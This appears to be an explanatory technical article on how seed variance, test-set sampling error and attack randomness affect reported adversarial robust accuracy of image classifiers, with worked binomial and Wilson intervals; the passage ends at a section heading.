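# Seed variance and test-set sampling error in adversarial robust accuracy

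## What a robust accuracy figure measures and what makes it vary

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. Researchers use it to rank classifiers and judge new training methods.

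Training a neural network classifier uses random numbers, so training it again with a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random number generator) produces a different network with a somewhat different robust accuracy. This spread is called seed variance. Robust accuracy also has test-set sampling error, because the test images are only a sample and another sample would give a different figure. Many published methods claim gains of one or two percentage points, which is small enough for both errors to matter.

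### The attack and the training method

Comparing classifiers requires a fixed limit on what the attacker may do, called the perturbation budget and written epsilon (ε). In the most studied setting, the attacker may change every pixel value in the image by up to ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of that range, or about 3%. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual budget is 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopted both values on the grounds that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere inside the budget.

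The standard way to look for a damaging perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes an attacker with full access to the network. From a current version of the image, $x^{t}$, each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's prediction gets further from y. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget. At each step, it uses the gradient to change each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that would increase the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than epsilon from the original back within that limit. After a fixed number of steps, the network classifies the resulting image.

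Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method on this attack. PGD adversarial training looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where S is the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows. The inner part finds, for each image, the allowed perturbation that hurts the network most. The outer part chooses the weights that make the average of those worst cases as small as possible. In practice PGD stands in for the inner maximum: at every training step it perturbs a batch of images, and the optimiser updates the weights on the perturbed images in place of the originals. A classical theorem by Danskin justifies updating the weights this way, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues leaned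 on the observation that the loss fell steadily in their experiments.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images to see how much the start matters. The attacks ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is some reason to expect that one random start will find a perturbation about as bad as another would.

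Each PGD step in adversarial training needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with ten steps per batch, a weight update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training (own calculation). Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, needed about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU cores to train the smallest network in their study once. Repeating every experiment ten times therefore takes a lot of compute, and researchers often don't do it.

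### Measuring robust accuracy

A classifier is robust on an image only if it gives the correct label for every perturbation within the budget. Checking this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack on each test image, count the images that the network still classifies correctly, and divide by the number of test images, which is 10,000 for CIFAR-10. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

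How loose the bound is depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against 7-step PGD, scored 87.3% on unaltered images (its clean accuracy), 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. The same network's accuracy therefore differed by 4.2 percentage points between the two attacks, where one point is 100 images out of 10,000. This is why papers write the number of steps after the attack's name, as in PGD-20, and a fair table uses one attack throughout.

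PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to two causes. One is the step size α, which the user fixes in advance and may fix badly. The other is cross-entropy, the usual loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its labels, yet it can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. Their replacement, AutoAttack, has no settings for the user to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence:

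1. A version of PGD with cross-entropy that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls.
2. The same algorithm with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and a wrong one by a difference among the network's own scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
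4. Square Attack, which ignores gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail. For one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein evaluated, the four attacks run separately left 51.72%, 49.32%, 49.81% and 58.12% of the images correct. The ensemble left 49.25%, seven images fewer than the strongest single attack (own calculation). The ensemble matters far more for other networks, one of which kept 69.62% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 26.93% against all four. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, and 48 had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points.

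AutoAttack has since become the common standard for measuring robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers on that leaderboard at the 8/255 budget. Papers that introduce new methods tend to report PGD accuracy as well. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports clean, PGD-20, PGD-100 and AutoAttack accuracy for its networks.

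### What a random seed controls

A random number generator started from the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. Training uses that sequence in several places. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, lists the network's initial weights, the order of the training images, and data augmentation, which makes random changes to each image to add variety. Gowal and colleagues use the common augmentation for CIFAR-10, which pads each image by four pixels, crops it at random, and randomly flips it left to right.

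PGD adversarial training also randomizes the starting point of the attack, with a new start each time an image is used in training. Gowal and colleagues use 200 passes through 50,000 images, so one run (one complete training with one seed) draws ten million each of crops, flips and starting perturbations (own calculation).

Fixing the seed should reproduce a run exactly if everything else stays the same, as *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. That condition is hard to meet because some operations on graphics processors are not deterministic. Jordan, following earlier work by Summers and Dinneen, finds that flipping a single bit in the starting weights can make two networks disagree as much as two with unrelated seeds, though this depends on how long training lasts.

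The seed does not change the training images, the network architecture or the hyperparameters, which are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). These settings can change robust accuracy a great deal. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, collected the settings of 21 published methods on CIFAR-10 and found batch sizes from 32 to 256 and weight decays from 0.0001 to 0.0005. In their experiments, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. The attack's starting point depends on both a hyperparameter and the seed. Researchers choose whether to draw it from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution, and papers differ on this choice, while the seed determines the particular point drawn.

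Seed variance is therefore only part of the possible variance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argue that a proper comparison should also resample the training data and repeat the hyperparameter search. In their experiments on non-adversarial tasks, resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much.

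### A model and a method

Suppose a paper reports that a new method reaches 51% robust accuracy. A reader may want to know how robust the network that the researchers trained and perhaps released is, or how robust a new network trained by the same method would be. People often take the 51% as an answer to both questions, although they are different.

Jordan's notation makes the difference exact. A training method 𝒜, with everything fixed except the seed, defines a probability distribution over networks, and each run draws one network h from it. Write R(h) for the robust accuracy that h would have on unlimited images of the same kind as the test set. The model's robustness is R(h). The method's robustness is the average over runs,

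$$R(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[R(h)\right]$$

A larger test set brings the measured figure closer to R(h), but only more training runs can show how far R(h) lies from R(𝒜). Someone deploying a downloaded network needs R(h), and results from other seeds are irrelevant to them. R(𝒜) matters to anyone who uses the recipe to train a new network, since their run will produce a different h. A claim such as "our loss function improves robustness" is also about R(𝒜).

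The robustness of a method is easy to confuse with the robustness of a single trained network. In the RobustBench leaderboard shown by Croce and colleagues, the "Method" column lists paper titles, but each row gives the score of one trained network. The same title appears at ranks one and three, for two different networks. Gowal and colleagues report both kinds of figure in one paper. They trained their baseline configuration ten times and gave the mean, 50.80%, which estimates the robustness of a method. For each hyperparameter setting in their main experiments, they trained two networks and reported the score of the one that did better on separate validation images, so that score describes a single selected network.

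### Where the noise comes from and how to state it

Four things can change a robust accuracy figure while the method stays the same.

- **Test images.** A different sample of 10,000 images would contain a different number that the network gets wrong under attack, which makes a figure near 50% uncertain by about half a point (own calculation).
- **Training seed.** Another run produces another network, with a spread of 0.23 points in the ten baseline runs of Gowal and colleagues.
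- **Attack randomness.** PGD starts at a random point and Square Attack searches at random, so a repeated evaluation of the same network can differ, by a few hundredths of a point at most in the checks that Croce and colleagues made on AutoAttack.
- **Choice of checkpoint.** A checkpoint is the saved state of a network at one moment of training, and Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% partway through training and had fallen to 48.6% by the end (own conversion from their error rates).

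Two statistics describe such noise, and papers print either of them after a "±" sign. The standard deviation measures how far single results scatter around their mean. For n runs with robust accuracies $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ and mean $\bar{z}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar{z})^2}$$

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. For a mean over n independent runs, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where s is the standard deviation across runs. As the number of runs grows, the standard error shrinks, while s approaches a fixed value. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which trains a text classifier under perturbation, reports s and a 95% interval for the mean. It calculates the interval by multiplying the standard error by a factor from Student's t distribution, which is larger when there are fewer runs.

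*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports PGD accuracies of 22.42, 22.23, 22.27, 22.12 and 22.52% for five runs of one method, on a version of the CIFAR-100 dataset in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The mean is 22.31%. The standard deviation calculated from these rounded figures is 0.16 points (the paper gives 0.15), so a sixth run would probably land within a few tenths of a point of the mean. The standard error of the mean is smaller, at 0.16/√5 or 0.07 points, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 22.1% to 22.5% (own calculations). All five networks were tested on the same images, so the interval does not include error from the choice of those images.

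Confusing the standard deviation with the standard error considerably changes how a result should be read. If the 0.23 points for the ten runs of Gowal and colleagues is a standard deviation, as is conventional, their mean has a standard error of 0.07 points. If it were a standard error, single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.73 points (own calculation), and a one-point gain between two runs would be unremarkable.

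### A gain of one point

Tables that compare training methods often give a single robust accuracy for each. Pang and colleagues, for instance, compare settings less than a point apart with one figure per setting. An invented example of the usual form, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | Runs | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50.0% |
| B | 1 | 51.0% |

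The network from method B classifies 100 more images correctly under attack than the network from method A. This doesn't show that B is the better method, because that conclusion requires the spread over runs, which can't be estimated from one run of each. With n = 1, the formula for the sample standard deviation divides zero by zero. Researchers would still normally put B in bold in a results table and conclude that it is better.

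## Error from a finite test set

A different set of 10,000 test images would have given both networks in the invented table above slightly different scores. The typical size of that change depends only on the number of test images and the accuracy itself, so anyone can calculate it from a published accuracy without training anything. Papers often leave it out. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, a neighbouring field in which a proof replaces the attack, and found no confidence intervals or other uncertainty estimates in any of them.

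### The binomial standard error

Take one trained network and one attack. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the network still labels test image i correctly under that attack, and 0 if it does not. The measured robust accuracy is the average of these outcomes over n images:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i$$

Now suppose that the test images are independent random draws from a much larger supply of images. Let p be the network's accuracy under this attack on the whole supply, which is its distribution-wise accuracy. Each $X_i$ then equals 1 with probability p, so its mean is p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so $X_i^2 = X_i$, and the variance is

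$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) = \mathbb{E}[X_i^2] - (\mathbb{E}[X_i])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent outcomes add up, which gives their sum a variance of np(1−p). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is the binomial standard error, named after the distribution of the number of successes in n independent trials. The true accuracy p is unknown, so in practice the measured accuracy replaces it.

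The same p applies to every image, even though some are much easier than others, because p is the chance that the network will be right on an image not yet drawn. If the network always succeeded on half of the supply and always failed on the other half, each new draw would still succeed with probability 0.5.

With thousands of images, the binomial distribution is very close to a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore

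$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If many people each drew their own test set and calculated this interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain p. The table gives the standard error and the interval, in percentage points, for accuracies of 50% and 94% (own calculations).

| Test images | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval at 50% | Standard error at 94% | 95% interval at 94% |
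|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.22 | ±0.44 | 0.11 | ±0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | ±0.98 | 0.24 | ±0.47 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | ±1.39 | 0.34 | ±0.66 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 0.47 | ±0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | ±3.10 | 0.75 | ±1.47 |

A network that scores 50% on the CIFAR-10 test set could easily have a distribution-wise accuracy of 49.2% or 50.8%. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images, so halving it takes four times as many. Measuring a robust accuracy near 50% to within ±0.1 points would take about 960,000 test images (own calculation).

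The columns for 94% are there because good CIFAR-10 classifiers reach about that accuracy on unaltered images. The product p(1−p) is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.056 at 94%, so the standard error at 94% is about half as large on the same images. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, with standard errors of 0.24 and 0.44 points (own calculations). One point is more than four standard errors at a clean accuracy of 94% but only two at a robust accuracy of 50%, so people used to clean accuracy may trust small robust gains too much.

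### The Wilson interval

The simple interval is unreliable when the accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, which would mean the network certainly fails on every image in the population. Its 10,000 failures are strong evidence that the accuracy is very low, but they can't rule out one in 100,000.

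The American mathematician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The simple interval calculates the standard error once, at the measured accuracy. Wilson's method instead tries every possible p, calculates the standard error that this p would imply, and keeps p if the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The condition is

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

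Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and solving it gives the interval

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

The extra terms move the interval's centre slightly towards 50% and keep its width above zero. For the network at 0.00%, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.038%, an upper limit of about four images in 10,000. For another leaderboard entry, at 0.26%, the simple interval is 0.16% to 0.36% and the Wilson interval is 0.18% to 0.38%. For a score of 50% on 10,000 images, the two intervals differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point (own calculations).

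The simple and Wilson intervals also differ when n is very small. In the instructions for their software, Croce and colleagues run a reduced version of AutoAttack, with two of its four attacks, on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 26 of them correctly under attack, or 52%. Under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images, the same network's robust accuracy is 59.53%. The full version is very unlikely to leave more of the 50 images correctly classified than the reduced one did, so the gap of 7.5 points comes from the choice of images. The simple interval for 26 out of 50 is 38.2% to 65.8%, and the Wilson interval is 38.5% to 65.2% (own calculations). Both contain 59.53%.

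The Wilson interval is more useful in attack papers than in defence papers, because attack success rates can come close to 100%. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on detectors of faked images and gives a 95% Wilson interval with every success rate. The interval requires no extra computation and is a sensible default at any accuracy.

### Evaluations on 5,000 images or fewer

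Researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers on the dataset's 50,000 validation images. Croce and colleagues thought running AutoAttack on all of them for every entry on their leaderboard would take too much computation, so they drew 5,000 at random, published the list, and evaluate every network on those images. Even so, AutoAttack took 1.6 hours on one GPU for a ResNet-18, a small network by ImageNet standards. All 50,000 images would take about 16 hours at that rate (own calculation), and larger networks would take longer.

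That ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 25.31%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2531 \times 0.7469}{5000}} = 0.0061$$

or 0.61 points, and the 95% interval is ±1.2 points, from 24.1% to 26.5%. The full validation set would have narrowed this to about ±0.4 (own calculations).

The interval is slightly wider at the top of the table, where accuracies are closer to 50%. In a copy of the leaderboard from May 2026, the best two ImageNet networks are at 59.68% and 59.56%, each with an interval of about ±1.4 points. They differ by six images (own calculations). Croce and colleagues noticed that using a different version of the software libraries could change a network's clean accuracy on the 5,000 images by up to 0.16 points, or eight images.

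Many papers use fewer images still, particularly when they attack large networks or compare many attacks. Some simply take the first 1,000 images of the test set. Recent papers show several versions of this economy:

- *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 1,000 for ImageNet, one from each class.
- *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images for each network, which gives an interval of about ±3.1 points for an accuracy near 50% (own calculation).
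- *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, chosen once and then kept, which makes the interval about ±2 points at 50% (own calculation).

A success rate can be based on fewer images than the stated test-set size. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* calculates attack success only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack. For a network with 75% clean accuracy, that leaves about 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet images. A success rate of 50% then has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of ±3.6 points (own calculations).

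Scores from a subset can also differ from published scores for reasons that are hard to separate. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench and attributes this to its cheaper evaluation, which uses three of AutoAttack's four attacks and a quarter of the test images. A weaker attack would raise the scores. But at 50% accuracy, the score on a random quarter of the test set would typically differ from the full-set score by about 0.9 points by chance (own calculation), so the subset may also be slightly easier than the full set. Every network in the paper was tested on the same images, and an easy subset would tend to raise all of their scores together, so comparisons within the paper are safer than comparisons with the leaderboard.

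The first 1,000 images in a file work like a random sample only if their order is unrelated to their difficulty. If the file is sorted by class, they may all come from one class, and the binomial formula does not account for this.

### The difference between two networks

Suppose that the networks from methods A and B had each faced their own test set of n images. Their errors would then be independent, and the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two variances:

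$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_A) = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

If two accuracies near 50% are each measured on 10,000 images and treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.71 points, and the 95% interval is about ±1.4 points. A one-point gain would have an interval from −0.4 to +2.4 points, which includes zero. The interval would widen to about ±2.0 points on 5,000 images and about ±4.4 on 1,000 (own calculations).

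Checking whether the two intervals overlap, as readers sometimes do, is too strict a test for a difference, even when the test sets are separate. Two intervals of ±0.98 points stop overlapping only at a gap of 1.96 points, but the interval for the difference excludes zero at a gap of 1.4.

Nearly all published comparisons use one test set for both networks, and then even ±1.4 is too wide. Two networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so a test set with many difficult images lowers both scores. The variance of the difference has a third term:

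$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_A) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{p}_A, \hat{p}_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the networks tend to succeed and fail together, and subtracting it shrinks the variance. Measuring it takes a paired comparison, which needs the result for each image, not just two accuracies from a table. The independent formula is still a useful conservative check. If a gain on the CIFAR-10 test set exceeds 1.4 points, test-set sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it, however the two networks' mistakes overlap.

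Many gains are smaller than that. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes a variant of adversarial training that needs less computation and reports 50.45 ± 0.20% under AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set, as the mean of four runs. This is 0.46 points above the strongest earlier method of its kind. The ±0.20 is the standard deviation over runs and does not include variation from the choice of test images. A gain of 0.46 points is 46 images, and the interval for the difference between two single networks on separate test sets extends three times that far on either side (own calculations). The gain could still be real, since the methods share a test set. But the paper did not rerun the earlier methods, so a paired comparison would need results from networks that it did not train.

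### The population behind a test set

All of these intervals are statements about a larger supply of images, and it is fair to ask what that supply is. ImageNet on RobustBench is the easy case. The 5,000 images are a random sample from 50,000 that actually exist, and anyone with enough compute could check the answer. For accuracy on those 50,000, the binomial interval is even slightly too wide, because a tenth of the population has already been measured. The standard correction multiplies the standard error by

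$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000-5{,}000}{50{,}000-1}} = 0.95$$

and takes the ResNet-18's interval from ±1.21 to ±1.14 points (own calculation).

CIFAR-10 has no larger parent set from which its test images are a random sample of unseen photographs. The dataset contains 60,000 labelled photographs gathered from the web, of which 1,000 from each of the ten classes were set aside at random as test images. The other 50,000 can't serve as the population, because the networks trained on them and do better on them than on new images. The population is therefore hypothetical and consists of all the photographs that the same procedure of searching, shrinking and labelling would have produced if it had continued. The interval for a CIFAR-10 score refers to that population, not to photographs in general or to the images that a deployed classifier would meet.

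Testing on images from a different population can change the accuracy by more than sampling error would. Croce and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect a new test set in the same way, and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on these datasets. This suggests that rankings tend to carry over, at least where the gaps are large, but the accuracies themselves may not.

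*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random and worst-case perturbations, describes CINIC-10 as a combination of CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet photographs with 90,000 test images. With that many images, the interval near 50% would be ±0.33 points (own calculation), a third of the width for CIFAR-10, but it would apply to accuracy on a different mixture of photographs.

The derivation also assumed independent draws, and the CIFAR-10 test set departs from this because it has exactly 1,000 images per class. Independent draws would give some classes a few more images than others by luck, and fixing the counts removes that source of variation. If $p_c$ is the network's accuracy on class c, the squared standard error becomes

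$$\frac{p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}_c(p_c)}{n}$$

where the subtracted term is the variance of accuracy across classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy differs a lot between classes, with deer among the weak ones. If the class accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points around a mean of 50%, the standard error would drop from 0.50 to 0.46 points (own calculation). So the binomial formula errs slightly on the cautious side here.

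Near-copies among the test images would have the opposite effect and raise the standard error. If every image had a near-copy that always got the same result, 10,000 images would carry no more information than 5,000, and the standard error would rise from 0.50 to 0.71 points. A few hundred near-copies would hardly matter. The formula also requires that nobody used the test images to train or select the network, which becomes harder to ensure as a whole field reuses one test set.

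Even when every assumption about the images holds, p is only the accuracy under the attack the evaluators ran, and testing more images with that attack would not reveal weaknesses to other attacks. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, with an interval of ±0.85 points (own calculation). An attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%, well below the interval. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added perturbations made against the network it was built from.

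One can also treat the test set as the whole population of interest. For a given network and attack, the number of correctly classified images among the 10,000 is then an exact count with no sampling error. If the question is which network scores higher on the CIFAR-10 test set, 51.0% beats 50.0% and no interval is needed. This is the literal reading of a leaderboard. It is coherent, but it gives up any claim about accuracy on other images, which is usually what people who train robust classifiers care about.

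## How much results move when the attack or the training is repeated

Evaluators can repeat a robust accuracy measurement by attacking the same network with new random numbers, or by training a new network and attacking that one. Repeating AutoAttack on the same network typically changes robust accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. Repeating the training typically changes it by a few tenths of a point, and in some experiments by one or two points. A ± sign in a results table may refer to either kind of variation.

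### Repeating the attack

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks. For three networks, they used the usual limit on the change to each pixel value. For the fourth, they limited the Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of the whole perturbation to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table also gives the standard deviations as numbers of images (own calculation).

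| Network | Dataset and budget | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation, images | Hours per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.82% | 0.016 | 1.6 of 10,000 | 11.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 0 of 10,000 | 15.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.84% | 0.018 | 1.8 of 10,000 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 25.31% | 0.010 | 0.5 of 5,000 | 1.6 |

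A standard deviation of 0.000 means that all four evaluations gave the same number of correctly classified images, because it would be 0.005 if one evaluation had differed by a single image. The ImageNet figure is consistent with four evaluations that differed by one image (own calculations). The network in the first row comes from Gowal and colleagues, whose own AutoAttack evaluation gave 62.80%, two images below the mean that Croce and colleagues found.

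A simple model shows how few images are responsible for this spread. Fix the network, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the attack breaks image i, taken over the attack's random draws. If the draws for different images are independent, the number of surviving images has variance

$$\sum_{i} q_i(1-q_i)$$

Only images that the attack breaks in some runs but not others add to the variance in the number of broken images, and each adds at most 0.25. A standard deviation of 1.6 images is a variance of about 2.6, roughly what ten images would produce if the attack had an even chance of breaking each one (own calculation). Almost all of the other 9,990 images give the same result in every run.

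Results vary a little more for single attacks than for the AutoAttack ensemble. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) includes three evaluations of another network by Gowal and colleagues, with a spread of 0.04 for PGD, 0.05 for Square Attack and 0.01 for AutoAttack. This makes sense because when one attack in the ensemble misses an image by chance, another will often succeed.

Changing the library version can move results more than changing the attack seed. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues saw clean accuracy change by up to 0.16 points between library versions, which is 16 times the standard deviation over attack seeds for the ImageNet network in the table (own calculation). They suspected small differences in how the libraries resize images, so they fixed the versions of both libraries. They saw no such effect on the other datasets and did not expect it to change the ranking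 of defences.

### Variance and bias

Repeating an evaluation measures its variance, the scatter of the results around their average, but not its bias, the distance between that average and the true robust accuracy. An attack can only bias the estimate upward, because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

The same probabilities $q_i$ make the difference precise. Let V be the set of test images on which some perturbation within the budget fools the network. One run of the attack overstates robust accuracy on these n images by an expected

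$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in V}(1-q_i)$$

Averaging a hundred evaluations gives a very precise estimate of the accuracy under this attack, but b stays the same. Restarts are different. An evaluator who runs the attack R times and counts an image as robust only if it survives every run reduces the overstatement to

$$b_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in V}(1-q_i)^R$$

If one run breaks an image with probability $q_i = 0.1$, the image survives 30 runs only 4% of the time (own calculation). An image with $q_i = 0$ survives any number of restarts, so restarts can't fix an attack that is unsuited to the network.

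Croce and colleagues describe a network whose creators reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowered accuracy by more than ten points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. This is a warning sign, because an attack with full access to the network should normally do better than one without it. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

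Bias can also reverse a comparison. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with PGD adversarial training and varied the loss that PGD maximises during training. They compared the usual cross-entropy with a margin loss, the gap between the best wrong class's score and the correct class's score. They evaluated the networks with a 40-step PGD attack and with a much stronger combination of attacks:

| Loss inside training | Accuracy under PGD-40 | Accuracy under the stronger attacks |
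|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% |

The margin loss scores 0.85 points better under PGD-40 but 2.01 points worse under the stronger attacks (own calculations). Repeating the PGD-40 evaluation would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain. In a more extreme case, Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with the MART method and extra data, and it scored 71.08% against 20-step PGD and 60.63% against the stronger attacks.

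Even strong attacks can give robust accuracies that differ by more than their random variation. On the best CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues trained, AutoAttack and their own combination of attacks agreed to within 0.08 points. On two CIFAR-100 networks, AutoAttack gave accuracies 0.64 and 0.82 points lower than their combination did. Both CIFAR-100 gaps are more than 30 times the standard deviation that Croce and colleagues measured over attack seeds on a CIFAR-100 network (own calculations).

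### Defences that are random at test time

Some defences use random numbers each time they classify an image, for example by adding noise to it, so the same network can give different labels to the same image. Croce and colleagues exclude these classifiers from RobustBench, partly because robust accuracy needs a different definition for them and partly because randomness makes the attacker's gradients noisy, which weakens standard attacks.

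*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* tests defences that perturb each image before the network classifies it, either with uniform random noise or with a method called Hedge Defense. On the network mentioned above, adding uniform noise raised the spread over three evaluations from 0.05 to 0.14 for Square Attack and from 0.01 to 0.03 for AutoAttack. The paper calls these spreads variances and says they are mostly around 0.1%, but they are probably standard deviations in percentage points. If they were variances, a value of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.3 points (own calculation).

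A random defence can also seem less robust than it is, because an evaluation such as AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which proposes a random classifier that may also decline to answer, points out that even an unaltered image will probably be misclassified at least once if it is classified often enough. For example, if the classifier gets an image right 99% of the time, the image has only an 82% chance of surviving 20 attacks that have no effect, each checked with one independent prediction (own calculation). The paper therefore uses a hypothesis test to estimate the probability of a correct prediction.

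Attackers can reduce the noise in the gradients by averaging. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, add a layer of random noise in front of a small network (ResNet-18) to make it robust to three kinds of perturbation at once. Their PGD attack averages the network's outputs over eight noise samples before computing each gradient, and takes 100 steps from each of ten random starts. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, under the usual per-pixel budget, the network with noise scores 44.8% and the network without it 48.8%. With so few images, test-set sampling error is about ±3.1 points for each network (own calculation), probably far more than the random variation of the evaluation.

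### Ten runs of one recipe

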